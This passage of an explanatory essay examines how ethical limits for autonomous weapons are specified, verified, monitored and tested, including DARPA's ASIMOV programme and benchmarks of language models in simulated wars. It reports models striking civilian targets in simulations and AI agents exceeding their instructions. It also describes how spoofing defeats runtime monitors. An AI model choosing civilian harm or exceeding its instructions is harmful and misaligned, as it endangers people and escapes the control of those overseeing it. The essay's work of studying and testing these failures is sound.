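
The advantage of the formal version over the English one is that a programmer can list all four cases and find the mistake before the weapon encounters someone who is surrendering.

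### Duties that arise after a breach

Rule 4 applies only once something has gone wrong. Philosophers call such a duty a *contrary-to-duty obligation*, and simple deontic logics handle it badly. Consider four statements:

- The munition ought not to dive at the weather radar.
- It ought to be the case that if the munition does not dive, it does not explode in mid-air.
- If the munition does dive at the weather radar, it ought to explode in mid-air, to spare the staff.
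- The munition is diving at the weather radar.

All four could be true together. Yet in standard deontic logic, the first two imply that the munition ought not to explode in mid-air, and the last two imply that it ought to. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm described this pattern in 1963.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas use a logic with *conditional* obligations, which depend only on the futures in which the condition is true. Once the munition is diving, only futures that include the dive count. In the best of these, it explodes before it reaches the staff, so it has an obligation to explode before reaching them.

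Their logic comes from the philosopher John Horty. It represents the future as a tree of branches and gives each complete branch a value. One action *dominates* another if its results are at least as good whatever other agents do, and sometimes better. Roughly, an agent ought to ensure whatever all its undominated actions would guarantee. With invented values, the munition's choice might look like this:

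| Action | The crew keep fighting | The crew surrender |
|---|---|---|
| Dive without an abort link | 5 | −20 |
| Keep circling | 0 | 0 |
| Dive with an abort link | 5 | 0 |

If the munition has an abort link, diving with the link open dominates the other two actions, so the munition ought to do that. Without a link, neither holding fire nor diving dominates the other. The munition then has no obligation to hold fire, even if the crew are almost certain to surrender, because dominance ignores probabilities. Under this logic, a weapon would be very dangerous if it were allowed to do anything it had no obligation to avoid. Arkin's requirement that a weapon fire only when obliged to would prevent the strike, because the munition has no obligation to dive either.

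In the same logic, duties can carry forward in time. If the commander ought to warn the clinic today or tomorrow and does not warn it today, she ought to warn it tomorrow. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas designed their work for machines such as self-driving cars, not weapons. They formalised part of an industry proposal for how such cars should behave and found that it allowed a car to facilitate an accident.

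### What other languages can express

The null response can still cause harm. A munition that runs out of fuel has to come down somewhere, and the options may be a road, a farmer's field or a clinic's roof. In 2016, Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues addressed such choices by ranking an agent program's available plans according to ethical principles. Nallur describes how they checked that an autonomous aircraft would choose a plan that raised no ethical concerns or, if every plan raised some, the plan that raised the fewest. He objects that the method assumes the designers have foreseen the context. For example, a program without information about refugees sleeping in the field may rank it as the best place to land.

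The Naval Postgraduate School, a US military university, developed a language for military robots, including ones capable of lethal force. *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2022) describes the language, which is based on the way officers command ships and grew out of years of work that included sea trials of underwater vehicles. A mission is a graph of goals, and a robot can leave a goal when it succeeds, fails beyond recovery, or detects that the goal has become incompatible with an ethical constraint. For example, a munition that detects a surrender could move from "attack the radar" to "circle and report". A constraint can also require the robot to consult a human commander before using lethal force.

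The school's mission *ontology*, a formal vocabulary of things and their relations, also records which goals each vehicle can carry out and which constraints it can identify. Officers can use it to check a plan before launch. However, it does not define when a breach is about to happen, so developers have to describe that elsewhere. It also relies on whoever wrote the plan to have already resolved any conflicts between ethical priorities.

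De Sanctis and colleagues built a system that enforces rules while a robot is working. They wrote nine rules for a robot that looks after diabetic patients in a rehabilitation centre. One is that at mealtimes the robot should gently wake a sleeping patient within five minutes or else alert a nurse. A similar rule for the munition could require it to obtain an operator's approval within 60 seconds or else fly away. Staff can change the rules without rewriting the rest of the robot's software. That is convenient in a hospital, but in a weapon it would give an enemy or an impatient commander a way to remove a limit during a mission.

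| Approach | What it can express | What people must supply | Built for weapons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arkin's governor | Prohibitions, a required obligation, a search for less harm | Certainty thresholds and acceptable damage | Yes |
| Dennis, Fisher and colleagues | The least bad of several plans | A ranking, and the situations to expect | No |
| Brutzman and colleagues | A change of goal when a breach is imminent; which vehicle can identify which constraint | The meaning of each constraint | For military robots, including lethal ones |
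| Shea-Blymyer and Abbas | Conditional duties and duties that carry forward | A value for every outcome | No |
| Drechsler and Plump | Ranked rules, hard rules and ties | The ranks | No |
| De Sanctis and colleagues | Nested exceptions and deadlines with fallbacks | A complete set of rules | No |

No language in the table covers everything the radar case needs: hard prohibitions, a duty to break off after an error, a fallback if the munition loses contact, and a way to choose the least bad place to crash. Engineers could probably combine these features, but more rules would create more opportunities for mistakes like the misplaced "unless".

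### The gap between symbols and perception

Rules written in any of these languages depend on facts supplied from outside the language. "Do not attack civilians" has an effect only if the program has the information that the target is a civilian, which usually comes from a classifier. Arkin's team called accurate identification a major assumption of their research. Brutzman and colleagues assume that a robot understands its situation well enough to recognise an imminent breach. Drechsler and Plump warn that a formally correct decision can still be inappropriate if the program's model of the world is wrong.

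Suppose the munition carries a governor whose rules are complete, consistent and correctly coded. The munition picks up the signal of a weather radar with two staff inside.

1. The classifier reports a military radar with a certainty of 0.96. The threshold is 0.95, so the program records a military target.
2. The map shows no clinic within 500 metres, and the program has no record of a surrender. No prohibition applies.
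3. The order to strike military radars supplies the obligation.
4. The damage estimate treats the two people inside as enemy crew, so it predicts no civilian deaths.

The munition dives and kills two civilians. Every inference was valid and the log will record no rule violations, but the first recorded fact was false. That error defeated three protections. The program treated the target as military when it applied the rule of distinction, left the staff out of the proportionality test, and found no civilians to protect when it looked for a less harmful way to strike. More rules that use the same label would not help, though a second sensor might.

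The certainty figure can also be misleading. If engineers calculate it from a test with equal numbers of military and civilian radars, it will be far too high wherever real targets are rare, as in the earlier example of base rates.

Part of the danger comes from how programmers word a rule, which they can correct. The two rules below look similar, but they differ when the program does not know what the target is:

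| What the program has recorded | "Do not strike if the target is civilian" | "Strike only if the target is shown to be military" |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian | Blocks | Blocks |
| Nothing either way | Allows | Blocks |
| Military, correctly | Allows | Allows |
| Military, wrongly | Allows | Allows |

The second wording fits the legal presumption that a person is a civilian in case of doubt. Arkin's governor meets a similar standard for the target itself, which it must identify before firing. But its prohibitions block a strike only when a formula is true, so a clinic missing from both the map and the sensor data does not prevent one. Requiring proof that no clinic is nearby would be safer, but it would block many legitimate strikes. Neither wording helps with the case in the last row.

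De Sanctis and colleagues tested their system on 750 randomly generated cases, and it chose the correct duty in every one. They simulated the robot's perception, so the robot never had to work out whether a patient was asleep. The result therefore shows that they translated the rules correctly into code, but not how often the robot would wake the wrong person.

Programmers can narrow the gap by choosing symbols that sensors can check, such as "inside this box", which depends on a position, and "less than 15 minutes since the search", which depends on a clock. "Surrendered" is harder to check because it depends on what people intend. The narrow rule described earlier can keep the coded set almost entirely within the permissible set P partly because it uses symbols that sensors can check.

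The naval ontology could at least reveal such a problem before launch. For the radar munition, the correct entry under "can identify surrender" would be "no", and the officers planning the mission would have to either add a drone that can watch the crew or choose an uncrewed target. But a person has to make the entry, and it can only be yes or no, so a camera that recognises raised hands at noon but not in fog could receive the same "yes" as one that recognises them in both.

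## Testing and proving that a weapon keeps to its limits

Testers should show the camera people with raised hands, at noon and in fog, and count its mistakes before anyone records that the weapon can identify surrender. Such tests only partly show whether a weapon keeps to its limits.

*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) defines *verification* as establishing that a system "conforms to the specified requirements". *Validation* means checking that those requirements are the right ones. Suppose they forbid strikes within 500 metres of the clinic. A team can verify that the munition never strikes within that distance, but if its fragments fly 700 metres, the requirement is wrong and the patients are still in danger.

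Let S be the set of actions that the specification allows. Verification is meant to show that the coded set C lies inside S, and validation that S lies inside the permissible set P. If both succeed, C lies inside P, but if only one succeeds, the weapon may still carry out wrongful strikes.

### Checking every state

*Model checking* is a method of verification in which a program explores every state that a system can reach and looks for one that breaks a stated rule. The narrow rule for the radar munition makes a small example. It allows a strike only if the signal matches, the source is inside the box, and no more than 15 minutes have passed since the drone's search. Suppose a programmer writes:

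- While searching, start lining up if all three conditions hold.
- While lining up, dive if the signal still matches and the source is still inside the box. Otherwise, go back to searching.

The munition is either searching, lining up or diving, and each of the three conditions is either true or false, so there are at most 3 × 2³ = 24 states. The property to check is that the munition never starts a dive unless all three conditions hold. The checker follows every possible sequence of steps and finds a violation:

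1. At 14 minutes 50 seconds, all three conditions hold, so the munition starts lining up.
2. Lining up takes 20 seconds, and the 15 minutes run out.
3. The signal and the position still match, so the munition dives at 15 minutes 10 seconds.

A dozen test flights would probably miss this fault, because it appears only if the munition finds the signal in the last 20 seconds. Once the programmer makes the munition recheck all three conditions before diving, the checker finds no violation in any reachable state, which proves that this program has the property.

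A computer can check all of the roughly one million combinations of 20 yes-or-no facts, but 60 facts have more than 10¹⁸ combinations. Engineers therefore try to keep the decision-making component small. Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) point out in *Verifying autonomous systems* that this component rarely uses exact sensor values. Other software signals when a threshold has been reached, which is a yes-or-no fact. The paper proposes model checking for the decisions, mathematical analysis and simulation for the control systems, and tests in real environments for the hardware.

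In many kinds of model checking, engineers must first write a simplified model of the software, which may contain mistakes. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) describes using a checker called AJPF, which instead examines all executions of the program itself. AJPF works on programs written in terms of an agent's beliefs, goals and intentions, where a "belief" is a statement that the program has recorded as true. According to *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026), AJPF checks the agent's code before it runs, so the checking does not slow the agent down. Engineers could also translate the properties being checked into ordinary language. This would help with validation, because an officer who cannot read logic might still notice that a 500-metre limit is too short.

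### What a proof about ethical choices establishes

The best-known proofs about ethical choices concern a system that Dennis, Fisher and colleagues built in 2016 to rank an agent's available plans by ethical principles. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) explains that a separate planner proposes the plans and labels each with the principles it would affect. The agent then ranks them using a policy written for that context. One of the proofs shows that the agent selects a plan that violates a principle only if every other available plan is worse.

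"Worse" here means worse according to the policy and the labels. The proof shows that the agent never picks a plan it believes is worse than another available plan, but it doesn't show that the belief is true. Suppose the munition runs out of fuel and the agent picks a field to crash in because the planner's label for it mentions only damage to crops. If the planner's map is ten years old and somebody has since built a school in the field, the munition hits the school and the proof is still correct. It would also be correct if the planner had overlooked an empty lake nearby, or if the policy ranked crops above people.

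Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees concern a system's decisions and not its overall effects, because nobody can model the real world precisely. They compare the agent to a person, whose behaviour we consider safe if she takes account of all the information she has and competently makes the safest choice she can. The comparison is reasonable for judging whether a system knowingly chose a danger. However, we also blame people for ignorance they could have avoided. A commander who never asked how old the map was could not defend herself by saying that she chose well according to it.

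The 2016 system reasons about ethics only in exceptional circumstances, and its designers also assumed that testing or verification had already made its normal behaviour ethical. That assumption may be sensible for a civilian aircraft, but it matters more for an autonomous weapon because the weapon's normal behaviour includes killing people.

These proofs also need a program with explicit rules. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) therefore recommends leaving a system's main decisions to symbolic components, whose choices engineers can check. A neural network that classifies camera images has no such rules. Researchers can prove some things about networks, such as that tiny changes to one particular image will not alter the label the network gives it. But they can't prove that a network recognises surrender, because nobody has formally defined what surrender looks like in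 a camera image.

### Monitoring during operation

Engineers can also check a weapon while it is operating. De Sanctis and colleagues distinguish monitors, which detect when a system deviates from its rules, from enforcers, which also correct the deviation. A monitor on the radar munition could compare its position with the box, its clock with the time limit and its number of attacks with the maximum. An enforcer could also block the dive if it would break one of these limits. Neither depends on how the classifier works, so both can be used with learned systems. The extra computing time need not be a problem, since De Sanctis and colleagues found it negligible on their care robot.

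The perception gap also affects monitors, because a monitor can check limits only against its sensor data. If an enemy transmitter shifts the munition's satellite-derived position by 600 metres, so that it appears to be inside the box when it is outside, a monitor that uses the same receiver will make the same error. A separate navigation system might reveal the discrepancy.

Detection can also come too late. Suppose a dive lasts 20 seconds, the munition needs five seconds to pull out, and the monitor needs two seconds to confirm that something is wrong. A crew who surrender in the last seven seconds will die even if the monitor works perfectly. The engineers could slow the dive, but the enemy would then have longer to shoot the munition down.

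Finally, someone has to decide what the weapon should do after a monitor raises an alarm. The munition can usually fly away, but if a gun that protects a hospital from rockets stops firing, people may die. Model checking can show before launch that some state has no acceptable response, while a monitor can show this only once the weapon is in that state.

### The rule of three

When nobody can prove a component correct, as with a classifier, engineers have to count its failures in repeated trials. If the failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When no failures occur, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. Because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, the bound is about 3/*n*,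 a result statisticians call the *rule of three*.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Flying time at 15 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 100 | about 300 | 75 hours |
| Above 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 750 hours |
| Above 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 7,500 hours |

A weapon with a failure rate above the bound would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of getting through the trials without a failure. This does not mean that the true rate is 95 per cent likely to be below the bound. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the engineers would then need about 47,000 trials in total to rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000.

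A clean-run test also rejects many weapons that are good enough. Suppose the tolerable failure rate is 1 in 100 and a licensing authority requires 300 trials without a failure. A munition with a true failure rate of 1 in 200, half the limit, has only about a 22 per cent chance of passing. To have a 90 per cent chance, it would need a rate of about 1 in 2,800. Longer tests that allow a few failures are fairer to the manufacturer, but they cost more.

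The trials must also give the munition a chance to fail. Flying it 30,000 times over an empty desert would test the engine but not the classifier. They must be independent too, which is harder to achieve. Suppose engineers fly the munition 3,000 times past each of ten models of civilian radar, and it never attacks one. The flights provide a great deal of evidence about those ten models, but they count as only ten trials of how the classifier handles civilian radar models in general. If the engineers chose the ten at random from a large number of models in use, the classifier could still mistake up to about 26 per cent of all models for targets every time.

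### Why war breaks the assumptions

The rule of three gives a bound on the failure rate only for the conditions in which the trials took place. Suppose a munition fails once in 50,000 trials when its receiver is not jammed and once in 100 when it is. If 1 per cent of the trials include jamming, the overall failure rate is about 1 in 8,300. In a war where half the missions involve jamming, the same munition fails about once in 200 missions.

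The engineers could correct for this if they knew how common jamming would be, but an enemy also looks for weaknesses and uses them repeatedly. If enemy troops discover that a certain pulse pattern attracts the munition, they can transmit it from a decoy in a field to waste munitions, or from the roof of a school to waste munitions and get pictures of dead children for propaganda. A failure that occurred once in 10,000 random trials could then happen on every mission.

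A proof by model checking covers every input in the model, including those an enemy would choose, so jamming can't make the program start a dive when its clock shows 16 minutes. Jamming can still make the program record a false belief. Engineers can search for such weaknesses by paying a team to attack the munition as an enemy would. If the team finds none, the rule of three does not apply, because its attacks are not a random sample of what a real enemy will try.

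### Measuring ethical readiness

In January 2024 DARPA, the US military's research agency, invited proposals for a programme to measure more than failure rates. According to DARPA's *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), the programme would develop benchmarks for how ethically difficult a use of an autonomous system is and how ready a system is for that use. It would not build weapons or write their software.

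The plan was to break down the US Defense Department's five principles for artificial intelligence (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable) into things a test can observe. A system would receive a readiness level for each principle, much as engineers already grade the maturity of a technology. Contractors would build simulators that generate scenes as a camera, laser or radar would detect them, and make the scenarios increasingly hard by adding deception, poor communications or changed orders. They would also specify "test ports", points at which an examiner can read a system's intermediate reasoning. These are valuable because a weapon that holds fire near a clinic may have done so only because it failed to detect the target radar.

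DARPA set targets for the benchmarks themselves. *Coverage* is the share of scenarios that a benchmark can assess, with a target of 80 per cent in the first year and 95 per cent in the second. *Repeatability* is whether its scores stay consistent when a scenario varies slightly, with targets of 68 and 95 per cent. A third measure, *compactness*, is higher for benchmarks that need fewer inputs. DARPA left its target to be set later.

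The definition of repeatability is ambiguous. In one place it is the share of trials in which the benchmark returns the *correct* level, but the worked example counts how many of 50 similar scenarios return the *same* scores. A benchmark that gave every weapon level 5 would be perfectly repeatable in the second sense. The second sense also ignores that some small variations should change the score. If the radar truck moves 20 metres and this puts the clinic within range of the blast, the ethical difficulty increases.

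In December 2024, DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts, with CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX Technology Research Center, SAAB, Systems & Technology Research and the University of New South Wales. It said the contractors were exploring several theoretical frameworks as well as quantifiability, safety and assurance, but did not describe each method. ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* gives some detail about one project, which Deane-Peter Baker leads at the University of New South Wales's Canberra campus, with colleagues from Arizona State University. The project's title, "Adversarial Generative Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems", suggests that it will generate scenarios designed to expose a system's weaknesses.

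T. J. Klausutis, the manager of DARPA's ASIMOV programme, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible". In January 2026, DARPA's public page, *ASIMOV*, still described only the programme's aims and reported no results.

### Who supplies the correct answers

A test of ethical performance needs a set of correct answers, or at least someone with the authority to judge the results. In DARPA's work, the contractors choose the first scenarios, and a government team can add others and evaluates the benchmarks. A separate group on ethical, legal and societal implications advises the contractors and reviews how the tested algorithms perform. The values to be tested come from military doctrine, humanitarian law, rules of engagement and ethical standards that can be listed. DARPA also treats adherence to the commander's intent as a key part of the work.

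The armed forces are well placed to verify whether a weapon obeyed its orders, but they are not impartial judges of whether the orders were right. If the rules of engagement allow too many civilian deaths, a weapon that follows them exactly could reach the highest readiness level.

Independent experts would help, but Statman and colleagues found that experts differ widely on how many civilian deaths are proportionate. If ethical difficulty means that thoughtful people disagree, the most difficult scenarios have no agreed answer. An examiner could use only clear cases, such as a crew that has surrendered or a strike that endangers thousands of people to destroy one obsolete radar. Such a test would still catch a bad weapon, but a good score would be little evidence of how a weapon behaves in doubtful cases.

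Some tests compare a system's decisions with each other, so testers do not need to know the right decision in each case. If the system would strike a radar with five patients at risk, it should also strike with four when everything else is the same. If it holds fire near a clinic, it should still do so when the only change is the patients' nationality. A system that fails either test has made a mistake, even though nobody knows exactly how many deaths would be proportionate. But a system that always strikes passes both, so consistency tests have to be combined with cases where the right decision is clear.

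### Language models in simulated wars

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Toby Drinkall's benchmark of October 2025, also works without an answer key for the right decision in a crisis. It counts choices that would be legally or morally alarming if a human approved them. Each of its 90 simulations began with the same aerial crisis. One language model controlled all six countries for 14 turns, and on each turn a country could choose up to three of 30 actions, from sending messages to bombing a hospital. Every model played ten simulations in each of three settings: the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

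Two of the four measures are legal, and count strikes on civilian and dual-use targets:

| | Gemini 2.5 | GPT-4o | LLaMA 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with at least one civilian strike | 16.7% | about a third | 66.7% |
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 0.90 | 1.50 | 3.47 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 14.77 | 16.83 | 17.43 |

Only Gemini and LLaMA showed a statistically reliable difference in the number of civilian strikes. The models did not differ reliably in their dual-use strikes. Region had little effect on civilian strikes, though two of the models hit dual-use targets more often outside the South China Sea.

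The two moral measures concern expected civilian deaths. Drinkall assigned each civilian or dual-use target a fixed death toll based on past attacks, such as 5 for a bridge, 86 for a refugee camp and 210 for a hospital. The average per strike was 17.6 for Gemini and 28.4 for LLaMA. Across the three models, the average rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A test with only one question per model would have missed this escalation.

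An average per strike can be misleading because less harmful strikes lower it. A model that bombs one hospital and 20 bridges averages about 15 expected deaths, while a model whose only strike is on a railway station averages 30. The fourth measure corrects for this by recording the most harmful strike in each simulation. The benchmark assigns no death toll to strikes on military targets, so it would count a strike on the radar beside the clinic, the standard case for proportionality, as harmless.

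A simulation like this can show that a model is capable of choosing a civilian target, and it lets researchers compare models under identical conditions, but it can't measure how often a model would choose such a target in a war. Drinkall notes that half the available actions were strikes, which may have encouraged aggression, and that the simulation left out random events and uncertain information. The number of runs is also small. Even if Gemini had never attacked a civilian target in its 30 simulations, the rule of three would still have allowed a true rate of up to about one simulation in ten.

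Newer models have done better on a different test, which Li and colleagues gave to nine models in early 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 92.0 per cent for compliance with the law and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 88.5 per cent, although GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4 per cent of the requests and Claude Opus 4.6 only 8.1 per cent. Refusal rates were therefore a poor guide to compliance, which is a reason for caution about tests that only count refusals.

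The researchers also removed or falsified part of the information. On a scale from 0 to 1, the tactical quality of Claude Opus 4.6's decisions fell from 0.84 to 0.74 when 40 per cent of a scenario was missing, and to 0.48 when conflicting reports replaced the same share. The models tended to follow one report arbitrarily instead of becoming more cautious, which an enemy could exploit by planting false reports.

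To get their answers, Li and colleagues had three experts in military law turn the legal principles into checklists, which three language models then applied. All three models were among the nine being tested. In a check on 27 scenarios, models using the checklists agreed with human experts 88.9 per cent of the time on average, compared with 71.1 per cent without them. Because about one verdict in nine was still wrong with the checklists, the 3.5-point gap between the two best models may mean little. The checklist for proportionality relies on case precedents, and international courts have provided very few.

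### Legal review and weapons that change

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party to the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy. The radar munition might be lawful over open desert and unlawful over a city, so a useful review would approve it only under stated conditions. A weapon can pass the review and still do things outside P, because the review covers law and not ethics. Each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the result, so outsiders often cannot tell how thorough the review was.

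A review of a rifle remains valid for years because the rifle stays the same, but software changes often. If the manufacturer updates the munition's classifier every month, the 30,000 trials of the old version do not establish the failure rate of the new one. Repeating them each month would keep about ten test ranges busy day and night. Rerunning the model checker takes much less work, which is another reason to keep the limits in a small, separate program that classifier updates do not change.

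Changes that look routine can also affect whether a weapon keeps to its limits. Engineers often compress a language model, storing its numbers with less precision so that it fits on a small computer. When Li and colleagues compressed Llama-3.2-3B from 16 bits per number to 4, its legal compliance fell from 31.0 to 7.5 per cent. Reviewers who tested only the full version would have missed this drop in the version given to troops.

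Munitions that learn in the field are even harder to test. If a hundred of them leave the factory with the same software and each learns from its own missions, they may all behave differently after a month, and nobody will have reviewed the changes. A state can avoid this by locking the software before launch and treating any later learning as a new version. Instructions alone are a weak safeguard for learned systems in general. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites incidents in which AI agents exceeded their instructions, and a lawsuit that California filed in November over alleged cyberattacks involving OpenAI's agents. Those agents were not weapons, so the incidents do not show how often a weapon would exceed its instructions.

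Even locked software can become unsafe as its surroundings change. If a country's weather service buys a new model of radar whose signal resembles a military one, a munition that passed its review last year may start attacking weather stations. A review should therefore have an expiry date and list the emitters that the trials covered, so that a commander can check whether the list includes the radars now in her search area.
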